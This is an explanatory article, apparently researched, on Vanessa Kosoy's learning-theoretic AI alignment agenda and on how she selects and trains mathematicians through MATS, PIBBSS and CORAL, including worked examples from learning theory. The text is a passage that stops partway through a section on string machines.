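# Vanessa Kosoy's MATS stream and the training of mathematicians for AI alignment

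## The research agenda and the programmes that recruit for it

Vanessa Kosoy is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people value. She leads the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that researchers could use to prove things about the safety of AI systems. Since late 2022 she has trained newcomers for this work, first at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and more recently through the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings people from other disciplines into the field. She looks for people who can already do original mathematics, typically doctoral students and postdocs, and teaches them the agenda.

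Kosoy's own route was less academic. She told Will Petillo, in an interview for his blog, that she took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and had a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, before papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter got her interested in general AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, began paying for her research, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her do it full time. She first described the agenda in 2018 and restated it at length in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which MATS later referred her applicants to.

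### What the agenda is meant to prove

Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world and uses those models to make long-term plans. The definition covers humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. Agent foundations is the general name for attempts to describe such systems mathematically. The LTA is one of these attempts, and its main tools come from learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can find out from data or experience, how fast, and with what guarantee.

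Kosoy's main argument for a mathematical model of agents is that it would let alignment researchers prove that a particular design is aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture and gather evidence for it, as cryptographers do. Such a proof would not make an AI system safe by itself, because someone would still have to check the model's assumptions against the real system. She notes that a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. She still thinks this approach is much better than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might hide an error.

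She also distrusts extrapolation from experiments alone. Measurements on existing systems may show a steady trend, but the trend can break at a larger scale or when developers switch to algorithms that behave quite differently, and without a theory nobody foresees the break. Kosoy told Petillo that she wants experiments too, but that theory has fallen behind. She thinks theory should improve even informal reasoning, as the concepts of heat and entropy help people think about engines.

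*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a dilemma to explain how its individual problems bear on alignment. If researchers do not understand some aspect of intelligent agency, any AI they design will either lack it or have it. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned systems. If the AI has it, nobody knows why or how, and since human values are a small target, the AI will probably miss them. The argument assumes that protection has to come from a highly capable autonomous AI, an assumption many people in AI safety would dispute. It also makes every open question about agency relevant, which is a good reason to do foundational work but gives little help in deciding what to do first.

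Another difficulty is that current AI systems use deep learning, which Kosoy says has no good mathematical theory. She told Petillo that the LTA might still matter in three ways. Someone may develop a theory of deep learning that connects with her theory of agents. The LTA may lead to new algorithms that people understand from the start. Or engineers may build systems by analogy with simple algorithms whose properties have been proved, as they built deep Q-learning by analogy with ordinary Q-learning, an older method for learning from rewards. None of these makes a theorem about a model agent apply directly to systems deployed today.

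Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time, and that most of the work still lay ahead. She therefore wanted to recruit more researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to a research programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy replied that the LTA has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel, and announced that she would put considerable effort into finding more researchers. In her interview with Petillo, she said the main bottleneck was the shortage of theorists.

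### Regret and realizability

The LTA starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its world, gives simpler programs more weight, updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so much of the agenda is working out what a theory of agents with limited computing power would look like and what it could guarantee about them.

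Guarantees in this part of learning theory are usually about regret, which is how much worse a learner does than if it had known its environment and followed the best policy. Suppose a gambler faces two slot machines, one paying 0.6 per pull on average and the other 0.4. Someone who knew which was which would expect to earn 600 over a thousand pulls, so a gambler who has to find out and earns 570 has a regret of 30. A regret bound is a theorem that caps regret for every environment in some class. If the cap grows more slowly than the number of pulls, the regret per pull shrinks towards zero, and the learner has in effect discovered which machine is better.

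AIXI has no such bound. It does well on average over a large ensemble of imaginable worlds, but it could still do badly in the one people live in. Kosoy wants guarantees for individual worlds, partly because the designers of an AI meant to learn human values need to know whether it will get enough information to do so within a reasonable time. Irreversible choices are one obstacle. If action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another, no learner can have low regret in both, because its first action permanently fixes the outcome.

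Most of the published work addresses the obstacle of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. Theorems show that its predictions converge to what actually happens if realizability holds. Those theorems no longer apply without that assumption, and Kosoy says that virtually all the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has relied on it.

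The assumption fails almost by definition for an agent smaller than its world. To use a hypothesis, the agent has to compute its predictions, so each hypothesis must take less computation to run than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, along with other agents and computers at least as complex. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Two agents that model each other have the same problem, because if Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the calculation never ends. A Bayesian agent with limited computing power is therefore wrongly certain that the world is simple enough for it to simulate.

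How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vinayak Pathak accepts that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but is unsure when learning requires an exact simulation. The doubt is fair, since people predict a great deal about the weather and each other from rough models. The goal of the LTA here is to explain when rough models come with a guarantee.

### Infra-Bayesianism

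Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a mathematician who writes online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism, which lets an agent reason about something without assigning it a single probability. For example, an agent might know only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It can accept a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, or it can take a sure 0.4.

A Bayesian must assign probabilities to the coin's possible biases. With a uniform prior over the range, the probability of heads is 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 and the Bayesian takes it. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and judges each option by its worst-case expectation, which is 0.3 for the bet and 0.4 for the sure payment, so it takes the payment. In expectation, this earns 0.3 less than the bet if the true probability of heads is 0.7, and 0.1 more if it is 0.3. The agent is guaranteed 0.4 wherever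 in the range the true probability lies.

The range is a simple case of a credal set, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Credal sets help with realizability because a hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole world. It can specify that every second digit in an endless sequence is zero and leave the other digits open, however complicated they are. The agent starts with a prior over many such partial hypotheses, and if the world fits one of them, the agent can learn this and use it. The truth must still lie inside one of the agent's sets, but that is a far weaker requirement than an exact description.

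Researchers dispute how much the framework achieves, and MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, which described Kosoy's stream to applicants, linked to a mostly critical review. Kosoy complains that people confuse infra-Bayesianism with the whole LTA, which also includes work on how learners can take advantage of the world being made of parts, and Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method for aligning an AI by having it learn a user's values and act on them.

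### MATS, ALTER, CORAL and PIBBSS

MATS, short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, began as SERI MATS, a joint project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It consists of streams, each with its own subject and admission criteria, usually under a single mentor. MATS now describes itself as a ten-week research fellowship based in Berkeley and calls its participants fellows; in Kosoy's time they were called scholars. Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, was an outside mentor with her own stream.

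The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli organisation that works mainly on AI policy, but also on unrelated issues such as salt iodization. It has been tied to Kosoy's research from the start. When it launched, ALTER announced that it had made an offer to a researcher to do mathematics related to her agenda. Kosoy had also advertised for a mathematician in April 2022, before she took on any MATS scholars. By the end of 2023 she sat on ALTER's board, and the organisation had a $316,900 grant from Lightspeed Grants for learning-theoretic work. A separate project in the United States had also started hiring for the agenda.

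That project became more important in 2024, when MIRI turned away from mathematical safety research. In the middle of that year, ALTER announced that its American sister project had hired Appel. Kosoy then became an ALTER employee. By the end of the year, ALTER listed her as principal investigator, with a team under her in the United States, for work under Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ALTER (2025) described the team as a separate organisation.

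Kosoy leads CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request on the website Manifund, she listed the team as herself and Appel and put the past year's spending at about $400,000. She asked for money to hire and train a third researcher for a year, but the request raised nothing. According to ALTER (2026), CORAL has funding from AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027, and Kosoy's salary still passes through ALTER. She keeps the title of director of AI research there. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, where her CORAL research serves as her thesis research.

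Fellows can choose Kosoy as a mentor at PIBBSS, as at MATS. PIBBSS runs its own activities and may apply its own admission criteria in addition to hers.

### The mentoring programmes from 2022 to 2026

Kosoy first mentored in the Winter 2022 cohort of MATS, as one of 17 mentors. MATS planned six weeks of part-time online training from November, then eight full-time weeks in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023, with possible two-month extensions. Candidates applied to a particular stream and answered its mentor's questions, which in Kosoy's case were mathematics problems.

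Kosoy joined her next cohort at the last moment, for logistical reasons, so she was not included in the original announcement. In her call for applicants at the end of October 2023, she referred to the cohort as Winter 2023. MATS uses the later year on its *Winter 2024* page, as does Kosoy in presenting the lectures she gave to these scholars. The cohort had 63 participants and 20 mentors.

In the same months, she had been planning her own internship, which would have brought researchers to Israel for a short period. The war began before she had officially announced it, and she postponed it indefinitely. She suggested that anyone who had heard of the plan and thought of applying might try her MATS stream instead.

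Kosoy tried again in February 2025. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) proposed a summer programme for two to four people from about 31 May to 31 August, mostly online, with a stipend and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. The best participants would be prime candidates for later grants or jobs on the agenda, which she called "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem". By her own account, interest was modest, and she asked people who had decided against applying to tell her why. Just over a year earlier, ALTER had received well over a hundred responses when it collected the names of people interested in mathematical alignment, but joining that list took little effort, while this programme required a mathematics test and a free summer. The plan ended for lack of funding, though too few applicants might also have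 become a problem, and Kosoy directed people to PIBBSS.

She mentored there that summer, and ALTER's mid-2025 update names one fellow, Matthias Mayer. Her call for the 2026 summer fellowship, dated 14 January 2026, repeats most of the cancelled programme's requirements and project ideas. It adds that exceptional fellows might receive a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if funding allows.

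Kosoy does not appear to have mentored at MATS since the cohort of early 2024. Her profile on the MATS site, *Vanessa Kosoy*, gives her current titles but no cohort. The MATS theory track for autumn 2026, which ran from 28 September to 4 December, had no stream on the LTA. The nearest was an agent-foundations stream on when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. At the end of 2026, PIBBSS is therefore her latest known route for recruits, who might then go on to a job at CORAL. Applications for the 2026 fellowship have closed.

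## How applicants are chosen and what the mathematics problems test

Kosoy has looked for much the same kind of applicant in every programme, someone who has already done original mathematics and is willing to apply it to AI alignment. MATS published the most detailed list of her criteria when she had a stream there. Ideal candidates had proved difficult original theorems and had turned a vague description of a problem or idea into something rigorous. They also knew how to search the literature for earlier work and fill gaps in their own knowledge. Kosoy also wanted some experience of writing mathematics in a crisp academic style.

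The fields Kosoy named were theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. These fit the agenda's subject matter. For instance, a credal set has to be closed, and defining what that means for a set of probability distributions requires topology. Computational complexity, control theory, algorithmic information theory, game theory, category theory and type theory earned bonus points. Statistical learning theory also earned only bonus points, even though the agenda is named after learning theory. Kosoy seems to have assumed that a good mathematician could learn it along the way. Her list included neither machine learning nor AI safety, although MATS as a whole wanted applicants to know alignment about as well as someone who had taken an introductory course in it.

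In her 2025 call, Kosoy described the typical applicant as a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, but did not require credentials. Applicants needed experience of proving original theorems, though these now had to be "non-trivial" rather than "difficult". A strong candidate would have at least one publication, preprint or comparable piece of work. Most people who have written a mathematics preprint are already in academia, so waiving credentials opens the stream to fewer people than it might seem to. Applicants also had to be seriously interested in alignment and at least considering it as a long-term career.

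The list no longer included the ability to make a vague idea precise, although the work depended on it. In a typical project, a participant would take an existing idea from the agenda and write a more detailed or rigorous account of it, perhaps proving some basic results. Kosoy would supply the ideas, so participants did not have to find a research question, but they often had to work out exactly what the question was.

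Her requirements for the 2026 PIBBSS fellowship are almost word for word the same, but she does not announce a mathematics test or say how many people she will take.

Other theoretical work on alignment does not always require a research record. A recent MATS theory stream studies how to estimate quantities by analysing their structure instead of using random sampling, the usual method. Its mentor asks for mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and does not require fellows to have proved anything new. The mentor prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, and lets fellows try several problems before they settle on one, usually by the third week. Kosoy sets a higher standard for proofs, but her recent calls are less explicit than the other stream's criteria about working without a clear question.

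### How the problems were set

Applicants to Kosoy's MATS stream worked on her mathematics problems at home, and she asked no other selection questions. For the Winter 2022 cohort, they had from 24 September to 24 October. MATS assessed the answers to mentors' questions together with each applicant's research experience. It warned that the questions could be quite hard, depending on the mentor, and that one strong application might be better than moderate applications to several streams.

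In its review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, Kosoy's second, MATS said it made applying difficult because it expected most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people and had too little money and mentor time to take every good applicant. It would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter. Rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, but MATS did not publish Kosoy's.

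Some mentors set quite different tasks. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, told applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem and then show him the results. David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (roughly, a system that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance) and why they preferred it. Applicants to either mentor had to use some judgement about what to try or which definition is worth having, whereas the person who sets a proof problem has usually made those decisions already.

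After applications closed for the early 2024 cohort, someone who had looked at Kosoy's problems commented under her announcement. They thought they could write proofs for questions 1 and 3, but only tedious ones with little insight that would generalise. They had no method for answering question 2. They asked how Kosoy had intended people to approach the problems, and what knowledge or skill she was testing. Neither the problems nor a reply from Kosoy appears to be public. The question is reasonable because an applicant in this position cannot tell whether a long, ugly proof counts as a success or means that they have missed the point.

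The entry questions for an online course in learning theory, which ALTER helped to run in spring 2025, give a better idea of the style. *Announcement*, by Gergely Szucs and Kōshin, says the questions were meant to help choose a group of people with similar mathematical ability and pitch the course at their level. Szucs, who has a mathematics PhD from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy on the agenda for two years, wrote the questions, so they are only indirect evidence of what Kosoy sets. He intended one to be fairly straightforward and the other to be challenging. Partial solutions were welcome, and applicants had to write them up in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. The organisers wanted applicants to be as skilled at mathematics as a university mathematics major, but did not require the degree or expect knowledge of any particular field.

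Applicants' questions give a little information about the problems. One person asked whether a "finite PONP", a term in the harder question, was a PONP with a finite set of states, and Szucs confirmed it. Another had trouble with a definition about distinguishable states. Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, explained that for every pair of distinct states, no sequence of observations could be compatible with both. The applicant had guessed a substantially different meaning from the word "distinguishable" and hoped that their application was adequate anyway. Reading papers on the LTA requires taking unfamiliar definitions exactly as written, and a short problem can test this well.

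### An illustration: prediction by majority vote

A standard exercise from learning theory illustrates the kind of reasoning involved, though it has no known connection to Kosoy's problems or to the course's entry questions.

Every morning a learner predicts whether it will rain, and every evening it finds out. It has eight hypotheses, each of which predicts either rain or no rain for every day. One of them is never wrong, but the learner does not know which. The learner discards a hypothesis as soon as it makes a mistake, and predicts whatever the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict, breaking ties however it likes. The exercise is to prove that the learner makes at most log₂(8) = 3 mistakes, no matter how many days go by.

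If the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong that day, because it went with the majority. It discards all the wrong ones, so at most four hypotheses remain after one mistake, at most two after two, and at most one after three. The learner never discards the true hypothesis, which is never wrong. After three mistakes, the true hypothesis must therefore be the only one left, and the learner follows it and is always right from then on.

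The same argument works for any number N of hypotheses. After m mistakes, at most N/2^m hypotheses survive, and at least one does, so 2^m is at most N and m is at most log₂(N). With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

No rule can guarantee fewer than three mistakes with eight hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses cover all eight possible patterns of rain and no rain over the first three days. Whatever the learner predicts each day, the weather can turn out to be the opposite, and one hypothesis will still have been right on all three days.

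The proof uses realizability only to show that at least one hypothesis survives. Suppose instead that each of the eight hypotheses is wrong exactly once, the first on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. Over a thousand days each is right 999 times, but the learner discards one a day and has none left after day 8. The theorem guarantees nothing about the other 992 days.

One repair is to reduce a hypothesis's weight when it is wrong instead of discarding it. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, which is halved each time that hypothesis is wrong, and the learner follows the side with more total weight. When the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side and is halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. The total starts at 8, so after M mistakes by the learner it is at most 8 × (3/4)^M. It is also at least the weight of the best hypothesis, which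 is 1/2 if that hypothesis has been wrong once. Hence 8 × (3/4)^M is at least 1/2, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes in a thousand days, even though all its hypotheses are false.

The standard of success has changed. The 2024 paper *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* gives the usual definitions, in which the setting is realizable if some hypothesis in the class gets every answer right and agnostic otherwise. In the agnostic setting, the learner tries to make few mistakes compared with its best hypothesis, which helps little if that hypothesis is poor. If the best hypothesis is wrong on 400 days out of 1,000, the argument above limits the learner to about 970 mistakes. Better algorithms can get close to 400, which still means being wrong on about two days in five.

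In the abstract for a talk at the University of Sydney, Kosoy named two traditional responses to the failure of realizability. One is agnostic learning, and the other is to compare the learner with the best policy in hindsight, even when an adversary picks the environment. She wrote that both have substantial shortcomings and proposed imprecise probability, which includes credal sets, as an alternative or complement.

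### What the problems measure

The main advantage of a problem set is that it directly tests whether applicants can prove things. A degree or a list of papers is indirect evidence, and co-authors may have done the hard parts of the papers. A self-taught programmer and a Stanford postdoc get the same questions. This matters because Kosoy says she does not require credentials, and she came to research through the software industry herself.

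The problems test the skill of formulating a question less well. The three-mistake bound takes a few lines to prove once stated. It is harder to notice that the proof assumes the truth is among the hypotheses, to decide that this is unacceptable for an agent smaller than its world, and to find a different statement that is both true and worth proving. An examiner can ask what happens without the assumption, but asking this shows the applicant where to look. Nanda's task avoids this problem but is much harder to mark. MATS made up for some of the gap by considering research experience, as Kosoy did in 2025 by looking for a preprint or something similar.

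It is unknown how well performance on Kosoy's problems predicts later research. MATS published some figures for a programming test it gave to some applicants to its experimental streams. Perfect scores were more common among accepted scholars (40%) than among applicants (15%), though mentors turned down some people with perfect scores. These figures don't show who did good work afterwards, and no comparable figures are public for Kosoy's stream.

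The test also takes up applicants' time. MATS accepted that its process would discourage some promising people, but said that many of the past applicants and scholars it had talked to found the problems fun and useful practice. Those conversations are less likely to have included people who looked at the questions and gave up.

### The response to the 2025 call

Kosoy's 2025 programme would have had a similar test. She planned to send out several problems in early April and close submissions on 1 May. The comments under her call include two possible explanations for the modest interest.

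Vinayak Pathak pointed out that applying would take a fair amount of time and wanted to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply. Kosoy added examples to the call. Another commenter had put off the decision until after the learning theory course, under the impression that the two were loosely connected. The course ran until the week of 21 April, which would have left little more than a week for the problems.

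Two comments are limited evidence, and neither person said the mathematics was too hard. Both reasons concern the order of events, which an organiser can change fairly easily. The course also had entry questions, yet it received what Gergely and Kōshin called a very promising number of submissions. But it asked for four hours a week over six weeks and no original theorems, so the comparison mostly suggests that more people want to learn this mathematics than are ready to spend a summer on it.

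Kosoy has since put recordings and homework from the course online with *Lectures on Statistical Learning Theory for Alignment* (2025), and suggested that anyone who felt ready for actual research apply to her PIBBSS track. The homework makes it easier for people to judge their own readiness before applying, since someone who can do it without much help has learned something about their chances.

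### Take-home proofs and AI

All of these tests relied on the applicant having written the proofs. In May 2026, Kearns and Roth reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools could develop and write rigorous proofs when prompted with only a high-level sketch. Both work on the theory of machine learning, which is close to Kosoy's field. Such tools can probably do much of the work on a take-home test, because its problems are precisely stated and a good PhD student should be able to solve them within a month.

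A correct solution written without supervision is therefore weak evidence that the applicant can prove theorems. It still shows that they cared enough to submit something, and perhaps that they can tell a good proof from a bad one, although they might have left that to the AI too. Banning AI would not help much, because a mentor can't reliably enforce the ban and it would mainly handicap honest applicants.

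A conversation about the solution would be more informative. In the rain example, a mentor could ask which step needs a true hypothesis, then remove that assumption and see whether the applicant can find the thousand-day counterexample or suggest a repair. This would take mentor time, which MATS considered its scarcest resource. But with two to four places and modest interest, Kosoy would probably need only a few interviews. They would also test whether applicants can reformulate a problem, which matters more if researchers increasingly sketch proofs and leave the details to a machine.

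Kosoy's 2026 call sets no rules on AI help. PIBBSS planned to use the interviews for its first winter fellowship, which had a July 2026 deadline, to help match fellows with mentors and develop their projects. A mentor who takes part in those interviews could check how well an applicant understands a submitted proof.

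## How scholars are taught and supervised

Kosoy selects for mathematical ability more than for knowledge of her subject, so new scholars have a lot to learn before they can contribute. At first she sent a private list of books and papers to people who asked for one. She hesitated to publish it because she had not read every entry in full and suspected that better sources existed for some topics. As requests increased, she posted it anyway as the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (Kosoy, 2023), nine days after advertising her second MATS stream. She went on using it with her scholars.

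The list opens with eight books on general mathematics and theoretical computer science, including complexity, functional analysis and category theory, followed by seven on the theory of AI. Kosoy picks out only a few chapters from most of the books. One of these chapters, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, covers online learning, the subject of the rain example above. The next six items are papers on reinforcement learning from 2005 to 2023, mostly about regret bounds and similar guarantees. Kosoy's own agenda appears only near the end. Most of the list is ordinary mathematics that a scholar could use elsewhere after losing faith in the LTA, but nobody could work through all of it during a ten-week fellowship.

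### Lectures and homework

Kosoy lectured on the agenda to her early 2024 MATS scholars and released the recordings that October as *Video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda*. The lectures leave out two areas in which she later offered project topics. One is metacognitive agents, which learn about the results of computations as well as about the outside world. An older recorded talk covers them. The other is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that it is part of.

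The organisers of the 2025 course in learning theory built it around problem sets because they wanted participants to be able to use the material directly, and had seen problem sets bring people to that point. Each week for six weeks, participants had a one-hour video lecture by Szucs, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems. The course grew out of questions that Szucs had written for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024. After the workshop, the organisers decided to design a course that would teach people enough to answer them. They realised that it would be long, and ran the six weeks as a trial of the first part.

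The course cost $200. Participants were to get back $25 for each week they attended and the last $50 for finishing, so it was free for anyone who stayed to the end. ARIA's funding made the refunds possible. The organisers do not appear to have published how many people finished. They base their case for problem sets on their own teaching experience. They have no plans to repeat the course. Since October 2025, newcomers have been able to study from the recordings, notes and homework, including recorded discussions of the homework, but nobody checks their solutions.

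### Learning infra-Bayesianism

Appel and Kosoy first set out infra-Bayesianism in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and the posts that followed it. They warned readers that the posts introduced many new concepts that build on one another, and they offered a group reading to help. In a note at the top, they now advise beginners to read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, because their sequence uses obsolete notation and is not designed for teaching.

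The two introductions present the material in different orders. Appel and Kosoy explain in their first post why credal sets alone do not give an agent a consistent way to update on evidence, and move straight on to more complicated objects. Gelb spends one part on the motivation and another on ordinary reinforcement learning before introducing anything new. Her third part uses credal sets to redefine regret and what it means to learn. The fourth applies them to environments where an action determines the next state only up to a credal set, and includes an algorithm for finding the best policy. She leaves the more complicated objects until part five, so a reader can stop after part four and still have a usable theory. Part five covers Newcomb's problem and its relatives, in which a predictor sets the rewards according to what it expects the agent to do.

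Some readers of the third part had trouble with its definition of regret, which takes the worst case within each hypothesis but averages over the hypotheses with ordinary probabilities. One of them asked how anyone could justify those probabilities in a theory that starts from uncertainty without numbers. One answer is that the probabilities can serve as weights, which make doing well under complicated, harder-to-learn hypotheses less important to the agent, and need not measure how likely each hypothesis is.

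Kosoy's MATS scholars did not have this introduction. Gelb's post on reinforcement learning dates from May 2025, and *Infra-Bayesianism*, a list of posts on the subject, dates her proofs for the material on Newcomb's problem to 3 December 2025.

### Calls, messages and drafts

MATS told applicants to expect a one-hour group video call with Kosoy each week. Between calls, scholars could write to her on Slack, where she usually replied within a day or two and occasionally chatted in real time when time zones allowed. She also gave detailed feedback on drafts.

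Over ten full-time weeks, this came to ten hours of calls for the whole group, while each scholar worked about 400 hours. A scholar who found a gap in a proof on Monday might not hear back until Wednesday. In the meantime, they needed to judge whether the gap was serious and have something else to work on. People usually learn to do this by doing research, which is a practical reason to ask for research experience even if the project is not very hard.

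With so little time for conversation, feedback on drafts was probably a large part of the teaching. Writing also exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in a call. A scholar could explain the majority-vote proof convincingly in a call without mentioning the assumption that one hypothesis is always right. When writing the theorem down, the scholar has to state its assumptions, and a reader can check where the proof uses them.

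Kosoy's planned 2025 programme would also have had weekly video calls, and she would have been available by text throughout. She intended to do most of the mentoring herself, perhaps with some help. The main difference was that MATS scholars worked alongside one another in Berkeley and spoke to Kosoy online, whereas the 2025 participants would have spent most of the three months apart and met for a two-week workshop in early or mid June. The workshop would have come soon after the start, when they were still learning the material and misunderstandings would have been easy to correct. For the remaining ten weeks or so, they would have lacked the daily company of other researchers that MATS provides.

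### Choosing a project

In both the 2025 plan and the 2026 call for PIBBSS fellows, participants choose a project from Kosoy's list and work on it alone or in a group. The nine examples in 2025 included compositional control theory, string machines and the learnability of credal set decision rules. These names mean little to newcomers who have not studied the agenda, so they depend heavily on Kosoy's explanations when they choose. In another theory stream, MATS fellows get time to try several problems before choosing one. Kosoy's calls do not mention a trial period, and there may not be time for one because participants have so much background to learn.

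A typical project gives a fuller or more rigorous account of an existing idea, which the participant writes up as a post for the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. One MATS scholar's post, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, expands a draft by Kosoy into a more accessible description of a research direction. Appel and Kosoy had divided the work on their original sequence similarly. Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote everything up.

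### An example: ambidistributions

Ambidistributions, another topic on the 2025 list, describe how much power an agent has over something. Kosoy has written a definition and a series of claims. She believes all or most of them are true but has not written out all the proofs in detail, so a scholar could start by doing that.

Suppose a machine will end up in state A or B, and the agent receives 10 for A and nothing for B. If the agent controls the machine, this offer is worth 10 to it. If a fair coin decides, the offer is worth 5. If the agent has no idea what decides, it can't count on receiving anything, so the offer is worth 0. An ambidistribution is a rule that gives a value to every possible offer in this way. Together, the values show what the agent controls, what is random with known odds and what it cannot predict.

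Most situations are mixed. Say the agent can press a red button, which leads to A with probability 0.4, or a blue button, which leads to A with an unknown probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent gets a reward of 10 for A, red is worth 4 and blue is worth at least 5, so the agent presses blue and the offer is worth 5. If it gets the 10 for B instead, red is worth 6 and blue might be worth only 1, so the agent presses red and the offer is worth 6.

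Kosoy's definition does not mention buttons. It only requires the rule to meet three conditions:

- If one offer pays at least as much as another in every state, its value is at least as high.
- Multiplying all the payments by the same non-negative number multiplies the value by that number.
- Adding a fixed sum to every payment adds that sum to the value.

A scholar can easily check that any set of buttons gives a rule of this kind. They would also need to prove the converse, that every such rule comes from some set of buttons, each with its own credal set.

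For any rule that meets the conditions, we make one button for each offer. To the button for an offer g, we assign all the probability distributions under which g's expected payment is at least the value the rule gives it. Pressing this button guarantees the agent at least that value when the offer is g. We still have to show that no button guarantees more for g.

Suppose the button for some offer h guaranteed more than g's value when the offer was g. Then no distribution could give h an expected payment of at least its value and g one of at most its value. If we subtract each offer's value from it, the third condition implies that the rule values both reduced offers at zero. By a standard theorem about separating convex sets, some multiple of the reduced g must pay more than some multiple of the reduced h in every state, by at least a fixed margin. The first and third conditions imply that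 the multiple of the reduced g is worth more, but the second condition implies that both multiples are worth zero, which is a contradiction.

The argument is short if the machine has finitely many states. Kosoy's definition also allows infinitely many, in which case the scholar needs some topology to show that the sets involved are closed and that the separation still works.

Another task is to decide when two sets of buttons are equivalent. Adding a green button that leads to A with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.95 changes none of the values, because red is at least as good as green for every offer. Kosoy therefore adds every button that makes no difference, and claims that the enlarged sets then correspond exactly to the rules. Her test for whether a button makes a difference compares it with any finite number of others at once. She left open whether comparing it with two at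 a time would be enough, and a scholar could try to settle that.

Other claims are closer to research. Kosoy uses ambidistributions to define an environment without traps, in which the agent can always achieve in the long run whatever it could have achieved from the start. This rules out irreversible mistakes like those possible in the earlier choice between actions A and B. She claims that agents can learn all such environments with finitely many states, even if each action determines the next state only up to a credal set. To prove this, a scholar would need to find a learning method whose average regret shrinks towards zero in every such environment as the agent looks further ahead.

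### What entry and projects demand

Applicants must have proved original theorems, but their projects may contain none. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which a scholar wrote during SERI MATS, states that its theorems are not original. One reason for the difference is that a good mathematician can work on an open problem for years without solving it, while carefully explaining an existing idea will usually produce something useful within three months.

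The agenda also needs people to write it up. In a 2023 talk, Kosoy presented a way of formalising recursive self-improvement, in which an agent gets better at learning, but she did not write it down until later. Other researchers can hardly start on a problem that she has not written down, which qualifies her argument that the LTA has many problems people can work on in parallel.

Making an idea rigorous can be hard even when the proofs are easy. Kosoy has tried to express precisely the feeling that mathematics never runs out of interesting structure. Her first attempt was roughly that any true hypothesis about mathematics can be improved to capture at least one more fact. This is true but boring, because one can add a fact by hand. Her second attempt required infinitely many new facts, and failed because a single added fact can have infinitely many easy consequences. She thinks her third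 version is probably true but has not proved it. A scholar working on an idea like this must notice when a statement is true for the wrong reason, and someone who has struggled with their own theorems is more likely to notice.

The entry requirement is probably higher than some projects need. A strong mathematics graduate who writes well could produce a good introduction to credal sets without having proved anything new. But Kosoy also uses these programmes to recruit for longer research jobs that require proving new results, and she cannot easily tell beforehand which write-ups will turn into research.

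## What the scholars produced and what they concluded

Kosoy's MATS scholars have published several projects that began as her ideas. One led to a paper with theorems, another is still mostly conjecture, and in a third the scholars did not find what they were looking for.

### String machines

Nur Çataltepe, a scholar in the early 2024 cohort, worked on a problem about automata. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and whose only memory is its current state. Reinforcement learning theorists often use automata to express hypotheses about an environment, and their learning algorithms tend to take longer when the automata have more states.

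A hypothesis can be much less complicated than its number of states suggests. Suppose an automaton has to determine whether every letter of the alphabet occurs an even number of times in a text. To track one letter, it needs two states, even and odd. To track all 26, it needs 2^26 states, or about 67 million, but 26 two-state machines running side by side can do the same job.

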